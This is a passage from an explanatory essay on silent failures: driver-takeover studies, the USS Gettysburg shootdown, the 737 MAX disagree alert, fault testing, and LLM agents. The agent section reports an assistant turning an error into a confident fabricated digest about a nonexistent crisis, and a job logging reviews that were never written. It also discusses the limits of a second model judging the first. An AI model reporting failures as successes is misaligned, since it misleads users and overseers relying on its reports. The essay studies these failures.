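This slowness is reasonable if the 998 shifts were free of faults. But the operator can count only the faults that somebody noticed, so silent failures make the machine look more reliable than it is. A good record is also a poor guide to how a machine will perform when it has just received new software or entered combat.

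Real operators don't calculate this way, and attention probably matters as much as belief. An operator who rarely checks a machine because it never seems to fail has fewer chances to see an odd reading.

### Drivers who get no warning

Researchers have measured how people respond to silent failures in cars that steer and brake themselves while the driver supervises. When such a car detects that it can't handle a situation, it may issue a takeover request, which is a warning to the driver to take control. In a silent failure, the car keeps driving without issuing a request.

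*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies. Louw and colleagues found that when lane-keeping failed silently, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than when driving manually. Mole and colleagues modelled takeover timing and showed that it varied systematically with the driver and the situation.

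A driver may brake late because a hazard is hard to see, so the most important comparison is with manual driving. If drivers brake later for similar hazards when the car is driving itself, part of the delay is due to supervising the car.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a display could help. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, half of them women, who were familiar with driver-assistance systems and had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year. In a moving simulator, each driver supervised a car on a loop through a virtual town, where the automation failed silently six times. The hazard was in plain view in three of the failures, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and hidden at first in the other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

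The researchers divided the drivers into four groups. One had no display, and the other three saw graphics projected onto the view ahead:

- **Perception:** coloured boxes around every object the car had detected.
- **Plan:** a green line showing where the car intended to go over the next three to five seconds.
- **Both:** the boxes and the line together.

During a failure, the display could omit the box around the hazard or draw the green line straight through the hazard. No alarm sounded, but drivers could see that the car was wrong by comparing the display with the road. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

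Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events that the paper tabulates, or about 15 percent. Forty-eight drivers with six events each should have produced 288 events, so 70 are missing. Depending on what happened in those, the true share could be from 11 to 35 percent. On average, drivers took control only about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened.

The displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. Conditions outside the car mattered much more. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. However, the study had only 12 drivers per display, and Wang and colleagues calculated that they had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

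The displays changed how drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the car. Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and went up to 7, and trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91.

| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.6 points higher | No significant difference |
| Plan | No significant difference | 16 points higher |
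| Both | No significant difference | 21 points higher |

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Using path analysis, a statistical method for estimating a sequence of effects, they multiplied each display's effect on awareness by the link between awareness and successful takeovers. For the perception display, this indirect effect was 0.840 × 0.512 = 0.43 on the model's scale, which is statistically significant. The remaining direct effect was almost zero.

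But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted. Someone who had just failed to take over might give a low rating because of the failure, so success could have affected the awareness ratings rather than the other way around. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. They also claim that drivers were more aware at night, but their results table shows the opposite.

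Drivers who could see the car's plan trusted the automation more than those who had no display, even though they gave their ratings just after events in which it had failed. This is a concern for anyone who designs such a display, because trust that rises without a matching rise in awareness could make silent failures harder to notice. The evidence is mixed because the path analysis, unlike the direct comparison in the table, linked the plan display to higher awareness as well as higher trust.

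A simulator can expose many people to the same danger without hurting anyone, so it is good for comparing displays. It is much less suited to showing how people respond after a system has worked reliably for a long time. These drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand, and then met six more in a single session. A driver whose car has worked for months would probably be less prepared, so the share who fail to react in ordinary driving may be higher than the 15 percent in this study.

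The experiment also counted a takeover as a success if the driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event. A driver who brakes hard half a second before impact at 50 kilometres an hour will still hit the obstacle at more than 30, and the study would have recorded the takeover as a success.

If the perception display worked, it was because drivers could see the road for themselves and notice when the display was missing a box. A fleet operator would need a camera image as well as the machine's list of detected objects to do the same.

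### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser was responsible for air defence in the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. A year later, the Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation report.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer who quotes the investigation, reports that Gettysburg had known problems with three systems it needed to tell friend from enemy: its IFF, Link 16 (a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions), and a system that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. In the week before the shootdown, the ship's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day. In the last five hours, the IFF failed and had to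 be reset five times. Nobody reported this to the strike group, although its standing orders required every US unit to have a working IFF.

The IFF failed intermittently and in several ways. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members told investigators the display sometimes showed old IFF data, omitted replies in the encrypted mode, or did not match the replies with the shared radar picture. Old data may be more misleading than a blank screen because it can look current.

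That night the group had carried out its first strike on Houthi positions, then spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones. The timeline of the main events combines Shukla's chronology with the account in Marine Corps Times, and all times are in Coordinated Universal Time on 21 December.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 18:00 | Gettysburg loses Link 16 for about three hours |
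| 21:51 | The strike aircraft have all landed, but patrol jets, tankers and a radar aircraft are still in the air |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching aircraft |
| 23:24 | The ship announces that it is engaging a target and fires a missile |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires another missile at the jet behind |
| 23:25 | A voice on the radio calls, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

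People in Gettysburg's combat information centre, where the crew directs air defence, believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired in what they considered self-defence.

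Other sources of information were impaired. TWZ reports that the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar, and that Gettysburg had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land. The jets had switched off their electronic-warfare equipment, as they normally would for a landing. The leading jet was flying at 300 knots at 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

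The first jet's crew saw the missile rise and thought it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later picked them both up. The crew of the jet behind saw the explosion and then a missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and both airmen considered ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact but doesn't mention how close it came. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

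The strike group supervised its ships by exception, under what the Navy calls command by negation, so Gettysburg could act within its commander's intent unless someone stopped it. Its superiors heard the ship announce the first engagement by radio, but they had about 40 seconds to stop the second launch and no reliable indication that the first had been a mistake. A faster cease-fire order could hardly have saved the leading jet. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose identification systems are all working, and that the known faults called for tighter control.

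### Faulty equipment or a bad decision

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention the equipment. It attributes the incident to a lack of integrated training between Gettysburg and the strike group, of "forceful backup" (speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake) on the cruiser, and of cohesion across the group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) similarly says the reports on all four of the group's serious mishaps point to inadequate training and poor performance by crews and commanders.

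Good evidence supports this explanation. TWZ reports that Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan the strike. According to Shukla, its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which did not show the plan for the defensive patrols. When strike jets received new orders to help defend the group, Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to express concern.

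The investigators also found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They cited several signs that the jets were friendly. But information available on a ship may not reach the person who has to decide. The investigators listed the poor condition of the IFF and data links among the circumstances, and found that the captain had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They blamed him partly because he could have understood and reduced these problems beforehand.

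The equipment faults mattered because the crew took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that the jets were not friendly. Suppose an approaching object is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile, and a working IFF gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly jets. If the object doesn't reply, the operator's estimate of the chance that it is friendly depends on whether they believe the IFF is working.

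| What the operator believes about the IFF | Chance that a silent aircraft is friendly |
|---|---|
| It is working | 1% |
| It is down half the time | 34% |
| It is down now | 50% |

An operator who doesn't know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system is down can reason correctly and still be almost certain that a friendly jet is a missile. If the operator knows about the fault, the lack of an IFF reply is not evidence either way, and the sensible next step is to look for other evidence, such as by asking the carrier whether it has jets on approach.

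Any explanation of the shootdown has to include both bad equipment and bad training. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so the fault alone can't explain why this crew fired. And a poorly integrated crew with a working IFF would probably have seen replies from both jets. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better backup.

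Several people had information that could have prevented the shooting.

| Information | Who had it | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| The IFF had failed repeatedly that evening | Crew members who had dealt with the failures | The new watch, the captain and the strike group |
| Jets were about to land on the carrier | The carrier's approach controllers | Gettysburg's combat information centre |
| How the defensive patrols would operate | The carrier's air wing | The officers directing Gettysburg's air defence |

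The case therefore most strongly supports the last of the five causes, a fault that someone knows about but the person on duty does not. Gettysburg's crew had noticed the IFF failures, logged them and reset the equipment, and several crew members knew that the IFF failed often. The new watch needed to know whether it was working at that moment. An intermittent fault makes that hard to pass on, because a handover note that describes the equipment as working may be correct when written and wrong an hour later.

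The strike group also did not learn of the five failures in the last five hours. It is less clear how much the group knew about earlier failures. Shukla writes that it was unaware of the IFF problems, while Marine Corps Times reports that it had left the failures essentially unaddressed, which might mean that it knew about some of them. If so, acting on the reports would have helped more than a better reporting system.

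The old data on the display may also mean that a check was missing. Showing the age of each IFF reply, or removing replies after a few seconds, would have made that kind of failure easier to see. Nothing in the published findings suggests that a threshold hid the fault or that a checker failed along with the IFF, but the Navy redacted many of the conclusions.

The IFF had been failing about eleven times a day, so the shootdown is not an example of long reliable service making people slow to notice a fault. Yet the investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working. The watch change probably explains some of this belief. The frequent resets may also explain some of it, if the crew had come to treat each failure as a routine nuisance that a restart would fix.

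By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other warships use, and had started 15 training initiatives. The officers who briefed reporters said the software work was still in progress. If the repairs make IFF failures rare, the crew on watch will have less reason to suspect one and will depend even more on someone telling them when the IFF is down.

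## Testing for faults the machine does not report

The work of finding unreported faults has six parts:

1. List the faults that no check covers.
2. Inject faults and see whether a warning reaches a person.
3. Ask for proof that a machine works, since a signal that it is running proves little.
4. Compare its output with an independent source.
5. Inspect machines that report no trouble.
6. Hand over known faults at every shift change.

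Listing and injecting faults should happen before the machines enter service and again after every software change. The other steps continue for as long as the machines run.

### Listing the faults that no check covers

Engineers often list faults part by part, which leaves out cases where every part works but the machine relies on a false assumption. To find these cases, engineers can list everything that must be true for the machine to act correctly and, beside each item, the check that would fail if it were false. If an item has no check, the machine could violate that condition without anyone being alerted.

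*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company in this field, gives an example of a warehouse robot on its way to a pallet. The robot moves at 1.2 metres a second, reacts after a quarter of a second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 20 centimetres, its stopping distance is

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

The robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear aisle, but its map is out of date and shows more. A list for this robot might look like this:

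| What must be true | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is harmless | Instruction filter | Pass |
| The robot can carry out the movement | Limits in the motor controller | Pass |
| The robot can stop before any obstacle on its map | Stopping-distance calculation | Pass |
| The map matches the aisle | None | Unknown |

The robot may still hit something even when every check passes. Designers could cover the case in the last row by making the robot slow down whenever its map is older than a set limit or its sensors can't see the aisle.

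Even a careful list will have gaps. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reviewed 15 silent failures of a personal assistant that runs on large language models (LLMs). The existing checks would have given a partial warning of two failures and fully caught none. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The list therefore has to grow with experience. Wu recommends recording how long each silent failure lasted and who noticed it.

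### Injecting faults

To inject a fault, engineers deliberately cause one, or feed the machine data that imitates one, and observe what happens. The fault should enter at the sensor or in the incoming data, and the test should follow it through to the person on duty. If engineers only switch on the alarm, as the Deep Space 1 team did when it commanded the beacon's tones directly, they don't test the check that should trigger the alarm.

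The people on duty should not know when the engineers will introduce the fault, but someone must be ready to stop the test. The engineers record whether the check tripped, whether the message arrived, and whether the operator noticed it and responded correctly. They then repair the first step that failed.

An outage in Wu's system shows why the test has to check that alerts reach a person. The gateway that carried the system's messages was down for nine hours, although three safeguards should have drawn attention to it. A filter for quiet hours blocked the emergency alerts, a monitoring program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

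Fault injection also exposes checks that do nothing. Wu's rule is to break the system on purpose after adding a check and confirm that the check fails. When one new check passed anyway, Wu discovered that 67 others had been passing for months while running an empty piece of code. The software had been looking for their instructions in the wrong field of a file.

Some faults go unreported only when they occur together. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, ran 19 scenarios in which software had to finish tasks such as issuing a refund, often while some of its tools were failing. In three scenarios where several tools failed together, a fixed workflow with fallbacks for expected failures continued without reporting an error. Eight tools that can each be up or down can fail in 255 combinations. Testing them all may be impractical, but only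 28 of them are pairs.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose engineers inject 300 faults and a warning reaches the operator every time. If the checks really miss a share p of such faults, and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the checks catch the fault in all 300 tests, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the checks miss fewer than about 1 percent of these faults. Dividing 3 by the number of tests without a miss gives nearly the same limit, so 30 such tests give a limit of about 10 percent, and about 3,000 are needed for a limit of 0.1 percent. One miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

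This limit holds only for the kinds of fault the engineers injected. If those kinds make up 80 percent of the faults in service, and the checks miss half of the remaining 20 percent, the checks miss 10 percent of all faults even if they caught every injected fault. The tests also have to be varied. If the 300 injections cover ten kinds of fault equally, the limit for any one kind is about 10 percent, because each had only 30 tests. Injecting the same fault 300 times into one machine shows little about the rest of the fleet.

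### The 737 MAX's disagree alert

A check can also stop working after it has passed its tests. Boeing's 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side of the flight deck, that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An alert on the pilots' display should have lit up if the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, relied on a single vane. False angle-of-attack readings contributed to both of the MAX's fatal crashes, which killed 346 people.

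*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the alert stopped working on most of the fleet. The staff sharply criticize Boeing, but they draw this history largely from records and statements from Boeing and its software supplier, Collins.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
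| November 2014 | Boeing specifies that the alert must not depend on an optional angle-of-attack dial |
| May 2015 | Boeing reports a separate fault: the alert can appear when the data from one vane are invalid |
| July 2015 | Collins fixes this in a way that makes the alert depend on the dial; Boeing retests the fault and accepts the software |
| May 2017 | The MAX enters airline service |
| August 2017 | Boeing's tests reveal that the alert does not work on aircraft without the dial |
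| September 2017 | Boeing puts off the repair until 2020 |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes; about 200 of the aircraft in service have a dead alert |
| 25 February 2019 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies corrected software |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX; Boeing has delivered one aircraft with the corrected software |

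The alert did not work for two years before anyone noticed, and it took another 18 months for the FAA to certify a repair. Boeing's retest in 2015 confirmed that the fault Boeing had reported was gone, but nobody realised that the alert had lost its main function on aircraft without the dial. Engineers could have discovered this by feeding a display without the dial two readings 15 degrees apart for 15 seconds. If they had tested only displays with the dial, 300 successful tests would have put the estimated miss rate below 1 percent, even though the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet.

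After the discovery, Boeing's reviewers concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety. One employee wanted a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing", and Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that Boeing informed the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. Claims Journal's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Faulty Alert on 737 Max* (2019) reports that the FAA later said telling airlines earlier would have helped reduce or eliminate possible confusion.

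A working alert might have helped on the day before the Lion Air crash. Mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, had fitted a refurbished vane that was wrong by 21 degrees, and their installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the false readings activated MCAS. The crew regained control by cutting power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, as an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had suggested. The alert would have shown the crew that the vanes disagreed, and might have led mechanics in Jakarta to the faulty one before the aircraft's last flight. The Indonesian investigators wrote that the lack of an alert would significantly reduce a crew's awareness of the situation.

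A working alert could plausibly have prevented the first crash, but this is far from certain. The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and Boeing had not designed it to prompt any particular action. The crew flying to Jakarta already had warnings about airspeed, altitude and control forces, so one more might have made little difference to them or to the mechanics. The Ethiopian flight lasted six minutes, which left its crew little time to use extra information. Boeing's safety board and an FAA board both concluded that the missing alert was not a safety problem. Even the committee's leaders agreed, in a November 2021 letter published with the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, that they had raised it as a matter of accountability and oversight. The FAA had told them that the alert still had to work on every aircraft because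 it was part of the approved design.

### Asking for proof of function

To test whether a machine works, the operator gives it a task with a known answer and checks the result. For example, the operator can have a backup system restore a file, a camera network find a test target, or an aircraft's IFF answer a query before take-off. The task has to vary between tests, because a machine stuck on its last output would otherwise pass.

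Wu describes a 13-hour failure that a sign of life would not have revealed. An agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, with no indication that the name had a special meaning. Text in that file caused the system to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. The model answered every message with the code, and the gateway removed the code before delivery, so the user received nothing. All the components were running as designed. A test message that required a particular reply would have exposed the failure at once.

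Status reports can be wrong in the same way. In another of Wu's cases, a weekly review job recorded that a model had written the review even when the call to the model had failed. A leftover-text filter had produced text that looked enough like a review to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Bholani's remedy for the failing tools would also miss faults that the tools don't report. The program finds another route when a tool fails, and it completed all 19 scenarios correctly. Bholani claims that it never skips a failure silently, but it detects failures from timeouts, error messages and refused connections. A tool that accepts a request and returns a wrong answer would pass as working. Bholani also designed both the program and the scenarios, so the result doesn't show how the program would handle failures that Bholani had not anticipated.

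### Comparing with an independent source

A machine can pass a test with a known answer and still get its real work wrong, so its everyday output should also be checked against an independent source. To avoid common-cause faults, that source should share as little as possible with the machine, including sensors, power, software and network. For warehouse robots, it might be a count of pallets at the loading door. If the robots report 400 deliveries and the count at the door is 380, someone has to find out which number is wrong.

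The longest silent failure in Wu's study lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external drive. The operators investigated and ruled out six explanations, from disk format to a loose connection. Their diagnostic tools often returned empty results, which the software recorded as normal. The operating system's own log finally showed that a security rule was blocking both the backups and the diagnostic tools, so the tools were not an independent check on the backups. Wu then changed the tools to distinguish between finding nothing and not having permission to look.

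### Inspecting machines that report no trouble

These tests will miss some faults, so people also have to inspect machines that seem to be working properly. How often they need to do so depends on how quickly unreported faults arise. Suppose each of 20 machines develops 0.02 faults an hour and has a detection coverage of 95 percent. Each machine then develops 0.001 unreported faults an hour, or one every 1,000 hours. If someone inspects each machine every eight hours and finds every fault, an unreported fault goes unnoticed for four hours on average.

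share of time silently faulty ≈ fault rate × (1 − coverage) × interval / 2

= 0.02 × 0.05 × 8/2 = 0.004

Each machine is silently faulty about 0.4 percent of the time, so an average of 0.08 machines across the fleet are silently faulty at any moment. The approximation works as long as the result is small.

| Interval | Share of time silently faulty | Silently faulty machines, out of 20 | Inspections per fault found |
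|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 0.08 | 125 |
| 24 hours | 1.2% | 0.24 | 42 |

Hourly inspection cuts the silent faults to an eighth but takes eight times as much work. If one inspection takes three minutes, inspecting 20 machines every hour occupies a person full time, while inspecting them every eight hours takes seven and a half minutes an hour. The interval with the lowest total cost is

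√(2 × cost of an inspection / (cost of an hour of silent failure × unreported faults per hour))

If an hour of silent failure costs as much as 60 minutes of the inspector's time, the best interval between inspections is √(6/0.06), or ten hours. If it costs 100 times as much, the best interval is one hour. Because of the square root, a manager who overestimates the cost of a failure fourfold will inspect only twice as often as necessary.

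Inspections sometimes miss faults. If each inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding a fault, the average silent fault lasts 12 hours instead of four, and the share of time the machine spends silently faulty triples to 1.2 percent. A fault that inspections can't detect will remain until it does visible damage, however often the machine is inspected. Inspectors may also grow careless when 124 of every 125 inspections find nothing. A manager can check for this by occasionally planting a fault to see whether they find it.

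Inspections also show whether the machines' own checks still work. In 1,000 hours the fleet should develop about 400 faults, of which the machines report 380 and the inspectors find the other 20. If the machines report 380 but the inspectors find 60, the machines are catching only 380 of 440 faults, or 86 percent, and a check may have failed. If all the checks failed at once and inspections took place every eight hours, each machine would have an unreported fault nearly 8 percent of the time.

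### Handing over known faults

Finding a fault helps only if the next person on duty hears about it. After the flight to Jakarta, the Lion Air captain reported a problem to an engineer and made an entry in the maintenance log. The entry did not mention that the stall warning had shaken the control column throughout the flight, or that the crew had cut power to the motor. The aircraft crashed the next day with another crew. A fuller entry would have given the mechanics much better evidence of what was wrong, though it might not have kept the aircraft on the ground.

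A useful log entry records what failed, how often it has failed, when it last failed, what the crew did about it, and what the next shift can no longer rely on. It should also include a test for the fault. If the fault comes and goes, as in the IFF on the USS Gettysburg, the incoming operator needs to repeat the test. The entry should stay open until somebody has shown that the repair works.

The list of faults to test for should include broken detectors as well as faulty machines. In August 2018, a year after Boeing discovered that the angle-of-attack disagree alert didn't work, its manual for Lion Air still described the alert as working. A pilot who trusted the manual would have taken the missing alert as evidence that the angle-of-attack vanes agreed.

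Software can store some of this knowledge. One of Wu's daily jobs never ran because nobody remembered to add it to the schedule, and a job that never starts leaves no error in a log. The system now compares the jobs that should be running with those that are.

### Silent failures in software agents

Unlike most machines, software agents built on LLMs can describe their own failures as successes in fluent prose. Wu's assistant, which has run on a single computer since March 2026, carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by WhatsApp and Discord. By June it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures in which the automatic indicators stayed normal for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person caught about 70 percent of them by noticing something odd in the output, such as a digest that seemed shallow or had not arrived.

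In four of the failures, the system turned an error into a plausible false message. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and another model received the error text instead of research notes. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. A missing digest might have made the user suspicious, but this one looked like proof that the job had run.

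Wu acknowledges the study's limits. The tests caught almost none of these failures partly because any failure they did catch was not counted as silent. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the data, so the longest silences may exceed 60 days. The 70 percent figure is rough. If it means 15 of the 22 failures, even a random sample would be compatible with a true share from 45 to 86 percent. The study covered only one system, whose attentive owner spent half an hour a week just reading its output. The owner and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ran the system, classified the failures and wrote the paper, and nobody independently checked the classification.

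Wu judges that checks added afterwards would now largely block a repeat of 13 of the 15 failures in the review. This is encouraging, but whoever wrote those checks already knew what had gone wrong. The study shows that someone still needs to read the output even when thousands of tests pass, though it can't establish how often other agents fail silently.

In *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, Liu (2026) claims that in every silent failure observed, the failing component reported itself as operational, and only wrong output or an outside audit revealed the error. Liu does not say how many cases this covers or how the components reported their condition. The claim is also partly true by definition, since a component that reported its own failure would not have failed silently.

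Liu ran more than 40,000 trials, but most of them measured other things. In one set, agents passed information to one another and lost 4 to 14 percent of the key points. In another, two programs wrote to the same data at the same time and corrupted it in 72 percent of trials. Both problems disappeared when Liu added protocols like his company's, which either require agents to confirm what they received or control access to the data. These results show that information can get lost between agents, but they don't prove that the agents reported themselves as healthy.

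Liu also concludes that disorder in such systems grows exponentially unless something outside the agents controls it. But the paper's measure of disorder cannot exceed 1, so exponential growth could not continue for long. The data also conflict with the claim that complexity makes matters worse. When some programs read data while others wrote it, corruption fell from 34 percent with two programs to 7 percent with ten. Liu designed both the tests and the remedy, so the results need independent replication.

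### Letting a second model judge the first

Nobody can read everything that a large fleet of agents produces, so developers may want a second model to read the output and flag anything suspicious. Wu used a daily "observer" model for this. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had faults of its own, such as a sampling error that made it report a cut-off passage where there was none. Wu gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it. Wu also cites research in which strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time about the quality of answers, but judging quality is a different task from noticing that a well-written answer is false.

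Suppose agents write 1,000 reports a day, of which 20 are false. The judge catches 80 percent of the false reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. It then flags 16 false reports and 49 sound ones, and misses four false ones. A person has to read 65 reports instead of 1,000, and about a quarter of those 65 are false.

The judge may do much worse on the errors that matter most. Suppose ten of the 20 false reports contain obvious mistakes, such as an error code in the text, and the other ten are plausible. If the judge catches 95 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the plausible ones, it catches about half overall and misses nine of the plausible ones. Engineers who tested it only with obvious mistakes would expect it to catch 95 percent of all false reports.

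A judge could easily have this weakness. If it had read the invented Hugging Face crisis together with the error messages behind it, it might have taken the messages as support for the story. If it had read only the digest, it would have had nothing to check the story against. Using a model from another developer may help, but two models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. The judge needs an independent source, such as the original articles or the log of failed requests.

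Engineers can test a judge like any other detector. They can insert false reports of each kind, including some based on corrupted data, and count the misses for each kind. They should also measure how many accurate reports the judge flags, and switch it off without warning to see whether anyone notices. Once the judge is in use, a person still has to read some of the reports it passes. In the example, four of the 935 unflagged reports are false, and someone who reads a random 300 each day will miss all four about one day in five. The daily reading has to continue because one clean sample reveals little about what the judge is missing.
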